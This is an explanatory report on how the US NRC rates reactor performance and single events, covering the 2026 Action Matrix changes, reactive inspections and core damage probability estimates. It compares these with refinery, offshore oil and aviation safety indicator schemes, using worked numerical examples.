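The staff wrote SECY-25-0045 under political pressure to reduce regulation. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 required the NRC to make its inspections more efficient, and a May 2025 executive order from President Trump required it to revise the Reactor Oversight Process to cut unnecessary burdens. The commissioners approved the staff's main proposals in January 2026 (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). Two of these proposals change what counts in the Action Matrix.

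First, white findings that owners identify themselves no longer count as inputs. Inspectors still check the repair, but during a yearly review of how the plant corrects its problems, which takes less effort than the Column 2 inspection. The staff wanted to reward owners for finding faults before an emergency exposes them. Gavrilas estimated that about 20% of white findings in the previous decade might have qualified, though old inspection reports did not always show who had found the problem. She acknowledged that the change could mask a decline and lead to disputes over who deserves the credit.

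None of the commissioners opposed this change. Marzano, in *Commissioner Marzano's comments on SECY-25-0045*, thought the staff could deal with the drawbacks but asked them to define "licensee-identified" clearly. That definition now determines whether some plants are in Column 1 or Column 2.

Under the second change, any number of white inputs leaves a plant in Column 2. Previously, the 2024 edition of the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* put a plant in Column 3 if it had three white inputs at the same time in one broad area of performance. NRC staff argued that each white input is of low to moderate significance and should get its own proportionate response, as green ones do. They also noted that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated white inputs since 2015, and that the NRC could depart from the matrix if a plant needed more attention.

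The vote on this change was three to two, going by the individual statements and the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2026), which lists Commissioner Weaver as approving the paper without partial disapproval. Wright (2025), in *SECY-25-0045*, also approved it and praised the staff for streamlining without compromising safety. Nieh (2025), in *Commissioner Nieh's comments on SECY-25-0045*, defended the change more fully, writing that the process "was not designed to be a predictive program" and that he trusted inspectors based at the plants to notice a decline.

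In *Commissioner Crowell's Comments on SECY-25-0045*, Crowell drew the opposite conclusion from the same record. He argued that three white findings in one area suggest a decline that needs more oversight, and that the rule could be working, since no plant had reached that point since 2015. Marzano called the change premature and wanted to see the combined effect of all the planned changes first. He argued that giving owners credit for their own findings would reduce the number of white inputs, so three of the remaining ones might be a better sign of trouble than before.

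The record since 2015 cannot settle the disagreement between Crowell and the staff, because a threshold that no plant crosses may be deterring bad performance or may be irrelevant. Keeping such a threshold also takes few resources, which weakens the efficiency case for removing it.

The NRC's own risk bands offer a better test. The white band covers increases in core damage frequency from 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 per year. Three white inputs near the top of the band would add up to almost 3 in 100,000, which would be yellow if it came from a single problem. Three near the bottom would add up to much less than one yellow. The old rule treated both cases as equal to a yellow, and the new rule treats neither that way. Adding up the estimated risks would distinguish the two cases, although the sum could be wrong if the problems interact. Many white inputs, such as those for emergency drills,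 have no risk estimate, but counting them under the old rule at least gave some warning of a pattern.

The NRC also changed how plants enter Column 4. Gavrilas had written that the criteria would stay the same, but the NRC's *Change Notice 26-022* (2026) lists them among the revisions. Previously, a plant could reach Column 4 if a yellow input, which marks a moderately serious problem, stayed open for more than five quarters while a white input was also open. The new text omits this route.

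The commissioners were also divided over cross-cutting causes. The staff proposed replacing 23 detailed categories with three broad ones, because inspectors and owners spent a lot of time arguing over which category fitted a finding. Wright and Crowell voted against it. Wright found the programme too subjective and wanted more objective ways to evaluate safety culture, while Crowell valued the early signs of decline it gave. Nieh supported the simpler categories but warned against a search for objective measures, since the NRC has few experts in behavioural science. The proposal passed, and the Commission told the staff to reconsider the thresholds for assigning a theme or find another objective way to assign one.

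The Commission also adopted Crowell's request that the staff use data to justify any further reductions in inspections. The NRC staff have since proposed a larger package that they project would contribute to a 38% cut in direct inspection hours.

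## How is a single nuclear event assessed?

Quarterly indicators are too slow to deal with a serious event, so the NRC handles individual events through a separate process. The plant's owner notifies the agency and later files a written report. The NRC decides whether to send extra inspectors to investigate, and risk analysts rate the event or the deficiency behind it.

Federal rules have long given owners one hour to notify the NRC after declaring an emergency, four hours after most scrams, and eight hours after finding certain serious faults. A written report on what happened and why is due within 60 days. When a transformer caught fire at the Waterford plant on 21 March 2024, the owner submitted its report 56 days later.

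The NRC has to decide whether to investigate long before that. Under its *Reactive Inspection Decision Basis for Power Reactors* (2023), staff generally record the decision within seven days of the event, while many facts are still uncertain.

### Deciding whether to send a team

The NRC can send three kinds of team. In ascending order of seriousness, they are a special inspection, an augmented inspection team and an incident investigation team. Staff estimate an event's risk if it meets any of eight qualitative criteria:

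- operation outside the conditions that the plant's design allows for
- a major deficiency in design, construction or operation that other plants might share
- significant damage to the fuel, the boundary that holds the cooling water, or the containment
- loss of a safety function, or several failures in the systems used to deal with an actual event
- any other possible implications for other plants
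- significant and unexpected interactions between systems
- repeated failures of safety equipment or repeated problems in operations
- questions about how well the owner is operating the plant

An uncomplicated scram, a single miscalibrated instrument or an isolated failure in a routine test usually needs no evaluation. If an event meets a criterion for evaluation, an analyst estimates its conditional core damage probability. This estimate determines which options managers have.

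| Conditional core damage probability | Options |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in a million | No extra inspection |
| 1 to 10 in a million | No extra inspection, or a special inspection |
| 10 to 100 in a million | Special inspection or augmented inspection team |
| 100 to 1,000 in a million | Augmented inspection team or incident investigation team |
| Above 1,000 in a million | Incident investigation team |

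The bands overlap because the first estimate is rough. In the first few days, an analyst may not know whether the crew could have restarted a failed pump, and the answer might change the estimate severalfold. If each band allowed only one response, the size of the team could depend on a guess. The overlap lets managers also consider how uncertain the estimate is and which qualitative criteria the event met. But it also gives them discretion, and critics had complained in the 1990s that the NRC's decisions were unpredictable.

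Larger possible responses involve more senior officials. The head of the NRC's regional office can decide alone to order a special inspection, but must consult two headquarters directors when an augmented team is also an option. The agency's executive director for operations chooses between an augmented team and an incident investigation team.

For events that weaken the containment, analysts also estimate the chance of a large early release of radioactivity. The bands for that probability are ten times lower, so a 1 in 10 million chance is enough to allow a special inspection.

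Some events can lead to an investigation or inspection without any risk calculation, often because the risk models leave out their causes. An intruder inside the protected area or an event that nobody understands well enough is grounds for considering an incident investigation team. A stolen weapon or a serious failure to carry out the emergency plan is grounds for considering a special inspection.

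### What the teams do

Experts from the NRC region where the event happened carry out a special inspection. An augmented inspection team also includes people from headquarters, other regions or outside contractors. Members of either team may have inspected or licensed the same plant before.

An incident investigation team is more independent. Under the NRC's (2023) directive on incident investigations, its members should, as far as possible, have had no significant part in licensing or inspecting the plant. A senior manager leads the team and reports directly to the executive director. The team needs this independence because it has to consider whether the NRC's own actions before and during the event were adequate. It has 45 days to deliver its final report, unless the executive director grants more time.

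The NRC separates finding the facts from assigning blame. An incident investigation team doesn't assess rule violations or decide when the plant may restart. Special and augmented inspection teams leave the review of the owner's long-term repairs to later inspections, because it could delay publication of the facts.

### The 2023 audit

The NRC seldom sends a team after an event. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Processes for Deploying Reactive Inspection* (2023) found 112 evaluations of events at power reactors from January 2018 to July 2022. Ten led to special inspections, and none led to a larger team. The auditors found another 28 evaluations that staff had filed under the wrong label, including three that had led to special inspections. In total, about one evaluation in 11 resulted in a team.

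Among the 112 evaluations, Region III sent teams after 4 of its 21, while Region I sent none after its 16. These numbers are too small to show that the regions applied different standards. Even if every region had sent teams at the average rate, a region with 16 evaluations would have had roughly a one-in-five chance of sending none.

The forms are better evidence of inconsistency. Staff had justified all their relevant "no" answers on 54 forms but not on 55 others. The missing justifications matter because a set of "no" answers can end an evaluation before anyone estimates the risk. Some regional staff told the auditors that the criteria were too broad and subjective, and several found terms such as "loss of safety function" and "repeat failures" confusing.

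The NRC had also withheld all but one of the 140 forms from the public. Its managers argued that publishing them would not improve public understanding and might cause needless fear when the agency chose not to inspect. The auditors disagreed, noting that the forms often contained nothing sensitive and that the public usually already knew about the events.

In December 2023 the NRC told staff to publish non-sensitive decisions, added the seven-day deadline, and listed ten kinds of event that usually need no evaluation. The revised criteria still use most of the terms that had confused staff. The audit did not establish whether the NRC failed to investigate any dangerous events, because the auditors reviewed the paperwork without recalculating the risks.

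### Calculating the probability of core damage

The NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events* (2025), a handbook for its analysts, draws on more than 900 past precursor analyses. If an event began with a disturbance, such as a loss of outside electricity, the analyst sets the probability of that disturbance to 1 and of all others to 0. The analyst then marks anything that failed or was out of service as failed, and adds up the probabilities of the remaining paths to core damage.

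Suppose a storm cuts off a plant's outside power and the reactor scrams. The plant has two emergency generators, and either can power the pumps that cool the core. Generator A fails to start, but generator B works, and the crew restores outside power a few hours later. A steam-driven pump, which needs only batteries for its controls, is also available.

| What else would have had to go wrong | Calculation | Chance in a million |
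|---|---|---|
| Generator B fails, the steam-driven pump fails, and the crew can't restore power within an hour | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.3 | 60 |
| Generator B fails, the steam-driven pump works, but the crew can't restore power before the batteries run out | 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.001 | 20 |
| Generator B works, but all the cooling pumps fail and so does the last-resort cooling | 0.98 × 0.0001 × 0.05 | 5 |
| **Total** | | **85** |

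The conditional core damage probability is 85 in a million, or about 1 in 12,000, which would allow either a special inspection or an augmented team. The analyst ignores the fact that generator B started, because B could have failed and the aim is to estimate how much protection was left.

If generator A has failed, B may also be more likely to fail, since a faulty part or a bad maintenance procedure could affect both. The handbook therefore has analysts use a software setting that marks A as failed and accounts for possible shared causes. If this raised B's chance of failure from 2% to 3%, the total would be about 125 in a million, which would move the event into a higher band, where an incident investigation team is an option.

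Analysts also have to decide what counts as a failure. If a generator takes 20 seconds to pick up its load when the rules allow 10, the regulator may treat that as a failure. The analyst may still model the generator as working if 20 seconds would have been soon enough to protect the core. If a part is damaged but might still work, the analyst can raise its probability of failure instead of marking it as failed.

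Human error is harder to estimate than equipment failure. The handbook recommends that analysts normally put the chance of an operator failing at a necessary task no lower than 1 in 100,000, even when the operator has plenty of time. It cites Three Mile Island, where the operators had many hours and still made mistakes.

### Scoring a fault by its duration

Staff discover many faults during tests, when no disturbance has occurred. For these degraded conditions, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted:

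increase in core damage probability = (core damage frequency with the fault − ordinary core damage frequency) × duration

Suppose there was no storm at the invented plant, and staff found generator A broken during a routine test. The plant loses outside electricity about once every 25 years. With A broken, each loss carries an 85 in a million chance of core damage. With both generators in ordinary condition, and treating their failures as independent, the chance is 6.6 in a million, because the first two paths in the table would then require both to fail. Counting only losses of outside power, the broken generator adds (85 − 6.6) ÷ 25, or about 3.1 in a million per year, to the chance of core damage.

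If A was broken for three months, the failure added about 0.8 in a million, which is below the precursor threshold of 1 in a million for degraded conditions. If A was broken for a year, the failure added the full 3.1 in a million and would count as a precursor.

Analysts are often unsure how long equipment was broken, because nobody was using it when it failed. If a part probably broke when it last ran, or if the cause is unknown, they count all the time since it last worked. If gradual wear caused it to fail at an unknown time, they count half that time. They usually add the repair time in both cases. A generator that failed a test 30 days after passing one, and took two days to repair, would count as broken for 32 days under the first rule or 17 under the second.

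Some faults get worse only while a machine is running. In most models, a generator must be able to run for 24 hours, so analysts count back from the failure to the point when it could no longer have done so. A generator that runs for four hours a month in tests takes six months to accumulate 24 hours, so it counts as broken for the six months before it failed.

Analysts usually cap the duration at one year, even for a design flaw that dates from the plant's construction. They note the true duration separately, but a 20-year-old flaw gets the same score as a one-year-old flaw.

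Duration helps explain which faults appear among the precursors of 2024. Eight of the ten were degraded conditions, and Hunter lists each as lasting at least 92 days. By contrast, an operator at Watts Bar mistakenly closed a valve in May 2024, disabling half of a cooling system while the other half was out for maintenance. The whole system was unavailable for only four minutes, and inspectors rated the mistake green.

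### Why a higher score may not make a precursor

On 24 July 2024, unit 1 of the South Texas Project lost its outside electricity and went into emergency shutdown. Its emergency generators and backup feedwater pumps received the signal to start. The NRC estimated a conditional core damage probability of 4 in a million and classed the event as a precursor.

The transformer fire at Waterford in March 2024 scored higher, at 6 in a million. It caused a scram and damaged a second transformer, so an emergency generator had to power part of the safety equipment. The feedwater controls then malfunctioned and overcooled the reactor. The resulting drop in pressure triggered the emergency injection system, but the pressure recovered before any water went in. The fire brigade put the fire out in 41 minutes. The NRC still did not class the event as a precursor.

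The two plants had different thresholds. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program*, the agency compares each event of this kind with a reference event at the same plant. In the reference event, the plant loses its main feedwater and the condenser that normally removes its heat, and cannot recover either, but all its safety equipment is intact. The plant's threshold is the probability of core damage in that case or 1 in a million, whichever is higher.

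At Waterford the threshold is 18 in a million, and the fire scored a third of that, too low to count. South Texas's event qualified, so its threshold must be no higher than 4 in a million. The NRC sets thresholds this way to filter out ordinary scrams. With a fixed threshold of 1 in a million, Waterford would have a precursor whenever it lost its feedwater and condenser, even if all its safety equipment was intact. The result would mostly reflect the plant's design.

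The drawback of this approach is that a more vulnerable plant has a higher threshold. The South Texas event was classified as a precursor, but that does not mean it was more dangerous than Waterford's, and the difference between 4 and 6 in a million is probably smaller than the uncertainty in the models. Because thresholds differ, comparing the number of precursors at two plants can also mislead. The bands for reactive inspections are the same for every plant, so Waterford's score of 6 in a million was high enough to allow a special inspection.

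### How much did the owner's deficiency add?

A precursor score measures how dangerous an event was, whether or not anyone was at fault. To rate an owner's performance, the NRC needs to know how much of the danger came from something the owner did wrong. It estimates this with the Significance Determination Process, which determines the colours of the inspection findings in the Action Matrix.

Inspectors must first identify a performance deficiency, which is a failure to meet a requirement or standard that the owner could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. They then answer screening questions, which are enough to rate many minor deficiencies green. For the rest, a risk analyst estimates how much each deficiency increased the risk of core damage. The colour bands match those in the Mitigating Systems Performance Index, so white starts at an increase of 1 in a million and yellow at 10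 in a million.

Small judgments can decide the colour. In September 2024, a test at the Grand Gulf plant in Mississippi showed that an emergency cooling pump would shut itself off after starting. The analyst assumed that the fault had lasted the maximum of one year, but allowed for the operators' ability to restart the pump. The result was 0.8 in a million, just within the green range.

The Significance Determination Process excludes dangers that the deficiency did not cause. Suppose bad maintenance had left the invented plant's generator A broken for three months before the storm. The precursor score would be 85 in a million, because the storm happened and A failed. But the owner did not cause the storm, so the analyst assumes that outside power fails at its usual rate of once in 25 years. The deficiency then adds only 0.8 in a million, which would be rated green. If the deficiency had also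 caused the loss of power, it would score almost 85 in a million.

The two methods also treat coinciding failures differently. If two pumps are broken at the same time for unrelated reasons, a precursor analyst calculates their combined effect, since the plant could use neither pump. Under the Significance Determination Process, the analyst rates each deficiency separately. This is fairer to the owner, but neither rating reflects the full danger the plant was in.

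When a single deficiency explains a degraded condition and there are no such coincidences, the NRC saves effort by using the finding's colour as the official precursor result. Seven of the ten precursors in 2024 are therefore listed only as a "White Finding", which could mean anything from 1 to 10 in a million.

In 2023, an emergency generator failed at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee. The NRC initially treated the failure as a likely finding above green at both reactors, but after reviewing the owner's evaluation, it decided that there had been no performance deficiency. Its staff found a minor violation involving maintenance instructions, but could not directly link it to the failure.

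Because there was no deficiency, there was no finding to rate, and the failure did not affect Sequoyah's position in the Action Matrix. The NRC's precursor analysts still had to score it. They estimated that it increased the probability of core damage by 10 in a million at unit 1 and 5 in a million at unit 2, which made it a precursor at both. If a deficiency had caused the same increases, the findings would have been yellow at unit 1 and white at unit 2.

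Cases like Sequoyah are common. Only 51% of the precursors from 2015 to 2024 came from findings above green, and the NRC identified the rest through separate analyses. A regulator that looked only at findings could miss many of the events that brought plants closest to core damage.

### Telling the public how serious an event was

In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale so that countries could describe the seriousness of events consistently. Level 0 is for events with no safety significance, levels 1 to 3 are for incidents, and levels 4 to 7 are for accidents. Each step up represents roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Three Mile Island is at level 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are at level 7.

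The scale covers radiation doses and releases that affect people and the environment, damage to barriers inside a plant, and the loss of protective layers. A reactor event that causes no release or damage can still be rated for lost protection. This rating depends on how often that type of disturbance is expected and how much of the safety equipment was available, so it does not require a full probabilistic risk assessment. But lost protection alone can't raise an event above level 3, however close it came to an accident, so the scale is better at describing actual harm than at ranking near-accidents.

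Ratings can also change as facts emerge. Japanese authorities rated the Fukushima accident level 4 on 12 March 2011, level 5 on 18 March and level 7 on 12 April. The IAEA warns in its manual against using the scale to compare the safety of plants or countries, partly because serious events are rare and countries report minor ones differently.

In the United States, the NRC must also report "abnormal occurrences" to Congress every year. The law defines these as unscheduled events that the agency considers significant for public health or safety, according to the NRC's *Report to Congress on Abnormal Occurrences Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The threshold is much higher than for a precursor, and the NRC found that no event at a commercial nuclear plant met it in fiscal 2025. That fiscal year included two of Hunter's 2024 precursors, the generator failure at Waterford and a faulty relief valve at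 South Texas.

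## How do the oil, chemical and aviation industries combine the two?

The NRC has risk models of US reactors, so it can calculate how close an event came to core damage, and its inspectors based at the plants can follow up the result. Refineries, chemical works, oil platforms and airlines seldom have both such models and on-site inspectors. Their schemes for combining totals with single events are simpler, and most leave more of the work to the operators.

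### Four tiers of refinery events

After the Texas City explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) called for an industry standard on process safety indicators. The American Petroleum Institute (API), a trade association, issued one in April 2010, based on definitions that CCPS had published three years earlier.

API's *Recommended Practice 754*, now in its third edition, sorts indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 cover releases, with those of greater consequence in Tier 1. Keim, presenting the scheme for the API, described Tier 3 as challenges to safety systems and Tier 4 as operating discipline and the performance of the management system. A pressure surge that a relief valve handles safely would belong in Tier 3, and a backlog of overdue inspections in Tier 4. The API considers Tiers 1 and 2 suitable for nationwide public reporting and intends Tiers 3 and 4 for use within a plant.

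An event can reach Tier 1 or 2 only if material escapes from the equipment meant to hold it. Even steam or compressed air counts if it hurts someone. The table gives the main criteria from API's *Guide to Reporting Process Safety Events* (2022), and a release needs to meet only one of them.

| Result of the release | Tier 1 | Tier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to a worker | Death, or an injury that keeps the worker off work | Injury needing more than first aid |
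| Harm to an outsider | Death or hospital admission | No criterion |
| Official order to the public | Evacuate or stay indoors | No criterion |
| Direct cost of a fire or explosion | $100,000 or more | $2,500 or more |
| Unignited flammable gas within an hour, outdoors | 500 kg or more | 50 kg or more |
| Unignited flammable gas within an hour, indoors | 50 kg or more | 25 kg or more |

For the substances most toxic to breathe, the outdoor thresholds are only 5 kg and 0.5 kg. Because relief valves are designed to release gas, a release through one counts only if it exceeds the threshold and also causes a further problem, such as liquid raining down or a road closure.

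Suppose a pipe joint fails at a refinery, and 1,800 kg of propane escapes outdoors in 40 minutes without catching fire. A contractor gets cold burns and misses two days of work, and the police tell nearby residents to stay indoors for two hours. The amount released, the injury and the order to residents would each alone make this a Tier 1 event. If only 400 kg had escaped, with no injury or order, it would have been Tier 2. But 400 kg released inside a building would have been Tier 1, because people there are closer to the gas and have fewer ways out.

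The thresholds for amount apply only if the material does not ignite. If all 1,800 kg had burned as it escaped, causing $80,000 of damage but no injuries or public orders, the event would have been Tier 2. This makes some sense because an unignited cloud can drift and explode later, but it means a large fire can fall in the less serious tier.

Companies also give each Tier 1 event a severity weight, which the API told the CSB it had made mandatory in the third edition. An event can get 1, 3, 9 or 27 points in each of five categories: harm to people, fire damage, amount released, disruption to the community, and environmental damage off the site. The propane release gets 7 points in total: 3 for the contractor's injury, 3 because the amount released was 3.6 times the threshold, and 1 because the order to stay indoors lasted less than three hours.

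This score mostly reflects the harm that occurred, whereas the NRC's conditional core damage probability estimates how much protection was left. The propane release would still score 7 if the cloud had stopped just short of a furnace. The scale also has a ceiling, so the deaths of two workers score the same as the deaths of 20. API warns companies against treating a higher score as a worse event or equating harm in different categories. But adding up the points does equate them, because one worker's death and $10 million of fire damage each add 9.

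The API uses hours worked as the exposure:

Tier 1 rate = (Tier 1 events ÷ total work hours) × 200,000

One hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours in a year. If the refinery had two Tier 1 events and its employees and contractors worked 1.6 million hours, its rate would be 0.25 events per 200,000 hours. If the second event scored 1 point, the year's total would be 8 points, and a rate based on points would be 1.0.

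The API considered other measures of exposure, such as the amount of material a plant processes, but chose hours worked partly because companies already had the data. Hours worked are a weak measure of exposure to explosions, because if a refinery automates and halves its workers' hours, its incident rate doubles even when the number of leaks stays the same. The API excludes hours spent on major construction projects, which would otherwise make a plant look safer while it was being expanded.

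Each year, participating companies send the API their figures, with a short account of each event and up to three causes from a standard list. The API then publishes totals for US refineries. The company that had the event is usually the one that examines it.

People often draw the four tiers as a pyramid, with a few serious events at the top and many minor ones below. This suggests that a company can prevent the serious events by reducing the minor ones. Mazri (2024), in *Neither Leading Nor Lagging*, objects that the pyramid came from studies of workplace injuries, and that nobody has ever shown a fixed relationship between minor and serious events for process accidents. Whewell (2012), giving an offshore regulator's view at a CSB hearing, called the pyramid theory largely discredited even for managing fatal accidents. He wanted each company to base its indicators on its own major hazards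 and the controls against them.

### A pair of indicators for each barrier

Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) had already proposed such a method in *Developing process safety indicators* (2006). HSE wrote this voluntary guide with the Chemical Industries Association after an investigation into major incidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland.

A company using the method first works out how a major accident could happen and which risk control systems, such as maintenance or staff training, are meant to prevent it. For each system, managers define a successful outcome and set a lagging indicator that shows when the system has failed to deliver it. They then choose the tasks that matter most to that outcome and set a leading indicator, which uses routine checks to show whether staff are doing those tasks properly. They set a tolerance for the leading indicator and follow up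 any result outside it. HSE calls this pairing of leading and lagging indicators "dual assurance".

Suppose a fuel depot relies on alarms to stop its tanks from overflowing. Its leading indicator is the percentage of alarm tests that staff complete on time, with a tolerance of 95%. Its lagging indicator is the number of times a tank rises past its safe level without setting off an alarm. If staff complete 98% of the tests but two tanks rise past their safe level without an alarm, the tests are probably missing faults. If staff complete only 70% and no tank rises past its safe level, the depot may have been lucky.

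HSE expects companies to investigate the events behind a lagging indicator as well as count them. A single failure of an important barrier is enough to start an investigation, even if nothing leaks. This threshold is much lower than the one for Tier 2, which makes it useful at sites where releases are rare.

In 2009 the journal *Safety Science* published a special issue of responses to Hopkins's finding that HSE's labels were inconsistent. According to Hopkins, the guide classifies three types of measure in three incompatible ways. The table shows how each way classifies the depot's alarms.

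| Measure | HSE's formal definition | Most of HSE's examples | Inputs versus outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm tests completed on time | Not covered | Leading | Leading |
| Alarms that fail a test | Leading | Leading | Lagging |
| Alarms that fail in use | Lagging | Lagging | Lagging |

The confusion matters if a company thinks one leading indicator is enough. A depot can test every alarm on time and find that many do not work, so Hopkins considers both the timeliness and the results of tests relevant.

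According to Mazri, who reviewed more than 20 contributions to the debate, Kjellén, Dyreborg and Hudson supported the distinction between leading and lagging indicators but disagreed about what it meant. Woods and Wreathall wanted to move on to more important questions, and Zwetsloot was more interested in whether indicators help a company learn. In his reply, Hopkins identified two uses of the terms and found that people applied neither consistently. In HSE's use, an indicator is leading or lagging relative to one barrier. In the other, everything before a loss of containment is leading and everything after it is lagging.

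Mazri thinks the distinction is not a sound basis for classifying indicators, but he credits HSE with shortening the chain between a company's efforts and a result it can check. The depot can show that fewer alarms fail in use, which is easier than showing that better testing prevented an explosion that was unlikely anyway.

Each pair covers only one barrier. HSE explains that major accidents usually happen when several barriers fail together, so someone has to compare the pairs to notice that the alarms and the shutdown valves are deteriorating at the same time. This seems a more serious limitation than the inconsistent labels.

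### Norway's total indicator

Norway's regulator set up its annual study of offshore risk to settle a dispute. In the late 1990s, unions and the authorities feared that offshore safety was getting worse, while company managers claimed that it had never been better. Vinnem (2025), who helped develop the study's method, recounts in *Risk Level project in Norwegian oil and gas* that unions, employers and the authorities oversaw the study jointly. Both sides quickly accepted the figures in the first report, published in 2001.

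The regulator is now called the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, or Havtil. The latest report, Havtil (2026), lists 20 defined types of hazard and accident, ten of which could lead to a major accident on an installation. They include oil and gas leaks, loss of control of a well, ships on a collision course and structural damage. Leaks from processing equipment count only if they exceed 0.1 kg per second.

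Analysts weight each event by the number of deaths they would expect from an event of that type and severity on that kind of installation. They then calculate the total:

total indicator = sum of expected deaths from all events ÷ hours worked

Finally, they rescale the result so that 2005 equals 100.

Suppose 20 small leaks, each weighted at 0.01 deaths, and one serious loss of well control, weighted at 0.6 deaths, occur in one year. The weights total 0.8, and the well event accounts for three quarters of that. If offshore staff worked 40 million hours, the indicator before rescaling would be two expected deaths per 100 million hours.

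The Norwegian measure is structured like the NRC's precursor index but uses expected deaths instead of the probability of core damage. Most of its weights are fixed in advance, so analysts do not have to model every leak. They assess especially serious events individually and include the results in the total.

In 2025 there were 32 near-misses with the potential to cause a major accident, the same number as in 2024. They were 15 well incidents, six cases of structural damage, five leaks, three ships on a collision course and three collisions. A Havtil press release gives the total as 34, but the categories in the report add up to 32. There were no fatal accidents offshore.

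Analysts individually assessed one event in which water mixed with gas surged up through a drill floor during a cutting operation, and the gas spread to several parts of the installation. This was probably the one well incident that Havtil classed as serious. The total indicator still fell slightly from 2024, perhaps partly because hours worked rose by about 8%, which lowers the rate for the same events.

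The number of near-misses has fallen from a peak of 120 in 2002 to between 30 and 40 in recent years, with most of the improvement before 2014. Havtil notes that because there are fewer events, each one now affects the total indicator more. Havtil therefore puts more emphasis on the three-year average, which has levelled off after a long decline.

Havtil also collects test results for barriers, maintenance records and, every two years, a survey of workers. Some of these were more worrying in 2025. The backlog of preventive maintenance on fixed installations nearly doubled in a year. Several types of safety valve, including the blowdown valves that release gas from equipment in an emergency, failed tests more often than industry norms allow. More than 40% of workers offshore and onshore thought inadequate maintenance had made safety worse, although their answers were more favourable than in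 2023. The total indicator may have fallen despite the backlog because the overdue work was unimportant, or because its effects had not yet appeared as leaks and well incidents.

The study does not rate individual companies because, Vinnem says, there are too few precursors to calculate a total for each one. Where the study has compared companies, it has used anonymous codes, and each company knows only its own code. He proposes combining precursors with injuries, barrier tests and survey answers, which would provide enough data to score at least the larger companies. He concedes that the combined score would be harder to interpret and that its value would depend on the weight given to each part.

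Helicopter flights to the installations have separate indicators. Specialists from the helicopter operators, the oil companies and Havtil judge how many barriers remained between each serious near-miss and a fatal accident. No event in 2025 was serious enough to count. The indicators exclude rescue training, so they do not include a helicopter crash that killed one person during such training in February 2024.

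### Separate rules for investigations and indicators in aviation

Countries regulate airlines under standards from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency established by the 1944 Chicago Convention. Annex 13 to the convention covers investigations of single events, and Annex 19 covers safety management, including indicators.

Annex 13 defines an accident as an event between boarding and leaving an aircraft in which someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft suffers major damage, or it goes missing. A serious incident is one in which an accident was highly probable, such as a near-collision that forced the pilots to take avoiding action. ICAO's guidance suggests judging that probability partly by how many defences remained, much as Norway's helicopter specialists do.

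The country where an accident happens must investigate it. It must also investigate serious incidents involving aircraft with a maximum weight above 2,250 kg, which includes all airliners. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built can send representatives, as can the airline's home country. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia in 2018, for example, Indonesian investigators led the investigation and American investigators took part.

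The investigating authority must be independent of the aviation regulator, so that it can examine whether the regulator's decisions contributed to the event. The sole aim of an investigation is prevention, and any proceedings to assign blame must be separate. The authority publishes a final report, if possible within 12 months. It can recommend changes but not order them. A country that receives a recommendation from foreign investigators has 90 days to explain how it is responding or why it will not act.

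Annex 19, which took effect in 2013, requires governments to set an acceptable level of safety performance for aviation in their country, and airlines and other service providers to monitor themselves with indicators and targets. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* adds alert levels, at which an operator should act on a worsening indicator. The manual's third edition shows how to calculate these levels from the indicator's mean and standard deviation over the previous year.

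Suppose an airline tracks unstable approaches, in which an aircraft is too high, too fast or not properly set up for landing. Last year's monthly figures, per 100 approaches, were 2.6, 3.3, 3.0, 2.2, 3.5, 2.7, 3.8, 3.0, 2.4, 3.4, 2.5 and 3.6. The mean is 3.0. To find the standard deviation, an analyst subtracts the mean from each figure, squares the differences, averages the squares to get 0.25, and takes the square root, which is 0.5. Any of three patterns then triggers an alert:

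| Pattern | Calculation | Alert level |
|---|---|---|
| One month above the mean plus three standard deviations | 3.0 + 3 × 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Two months in a row above the mean plus two standard deviations | 3.0 + 2 × 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Three months in a row above the mean plus one standard deviation | 3.0 + 0.5 | 3.5 |

This year's figures for January to April are 3.3, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.9. April triggers an alert because it is the third month in a row above 3.5, although no month has reached 4.0. The airline also has a target, such as cutting the yearly average by 5% to 2.85. It can miss that target in a year with no alerts, or still meet it after an alert.

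These alert levels detect changes in an airline's own record, so an airline that is consistently bad will not trigger them. Erratic results also raise the levels. If the standard deviation had been 1.0, a single month would have had to exceed 6.0 to trigger an alert. The airline recalculates the levels every year, so a gradual decline in safety can raise them too. The NRC avoids these problems by applying the same scram thresholds to every plant, but its indicator would miss a doubling in a plant's scram rate if the rate stayed in the green band.

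An airline must look for a cause after an alert, but the alert does not start an Annex 13 investigation. Investigators examine serious incidents whether or not there has been an alert. The two systems connect mainly after an investigation, when its findings lead an airline to correct a hazard or start counting something new.

### Who sets the trigger and who investigates

| Scheme | Who sets the trigger | Who investigates an event | What the public sees | Does an event change the operator's rating? |
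|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended Practice 754 | The API | The company | Totals for US refineries | No |
| Paired indicators | The company, for each barrier | The company | Nothing, unless the company publishes it | No |
| Norway's risk study | The regulator, with unions and employers | The company, and the regulator for some serious events | National results, without company scores | No |
| Aviation, Annex 13 | ICAO | A national authority independent of the regulator | The final report | Not automatically |
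| Aviation, Annex 19 | The airline, under its regulator's supervision | The airline | Usually only national figures | Not automatically |

None of these schemes has an equivalent of the Action Matrix, in which one serious finding moves a plant to closer oversight. After an event, an aviation authority can still suspend an airline's certificate, and HSE or Havtil can order a company to stop dangerous work, but officials have to decide each case under separate powers.

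Without ratings, the public has less information for comparing operators. People living near an American reactor can look up the colour of each of its indicators. People living near a refinery cannot learn its Tier 1 rate from the API's national totals, so they have to rely on whatever the company publishes.

Aviation has the strongest safeguards for the independence of investigations. The CSB independently investigates some of the worst chemical accidents in the United States, but companies investigate most Tier 1 and Tier 2 events themselves. The NRC's closest equivalent is an incident investigation team, and the NRC itself decides whether to send one. In aviation, Annex 13 requires an investigation after a serious incident involving an airliner even if nobody was hurt, and the regulator has no say in whether it takes place.

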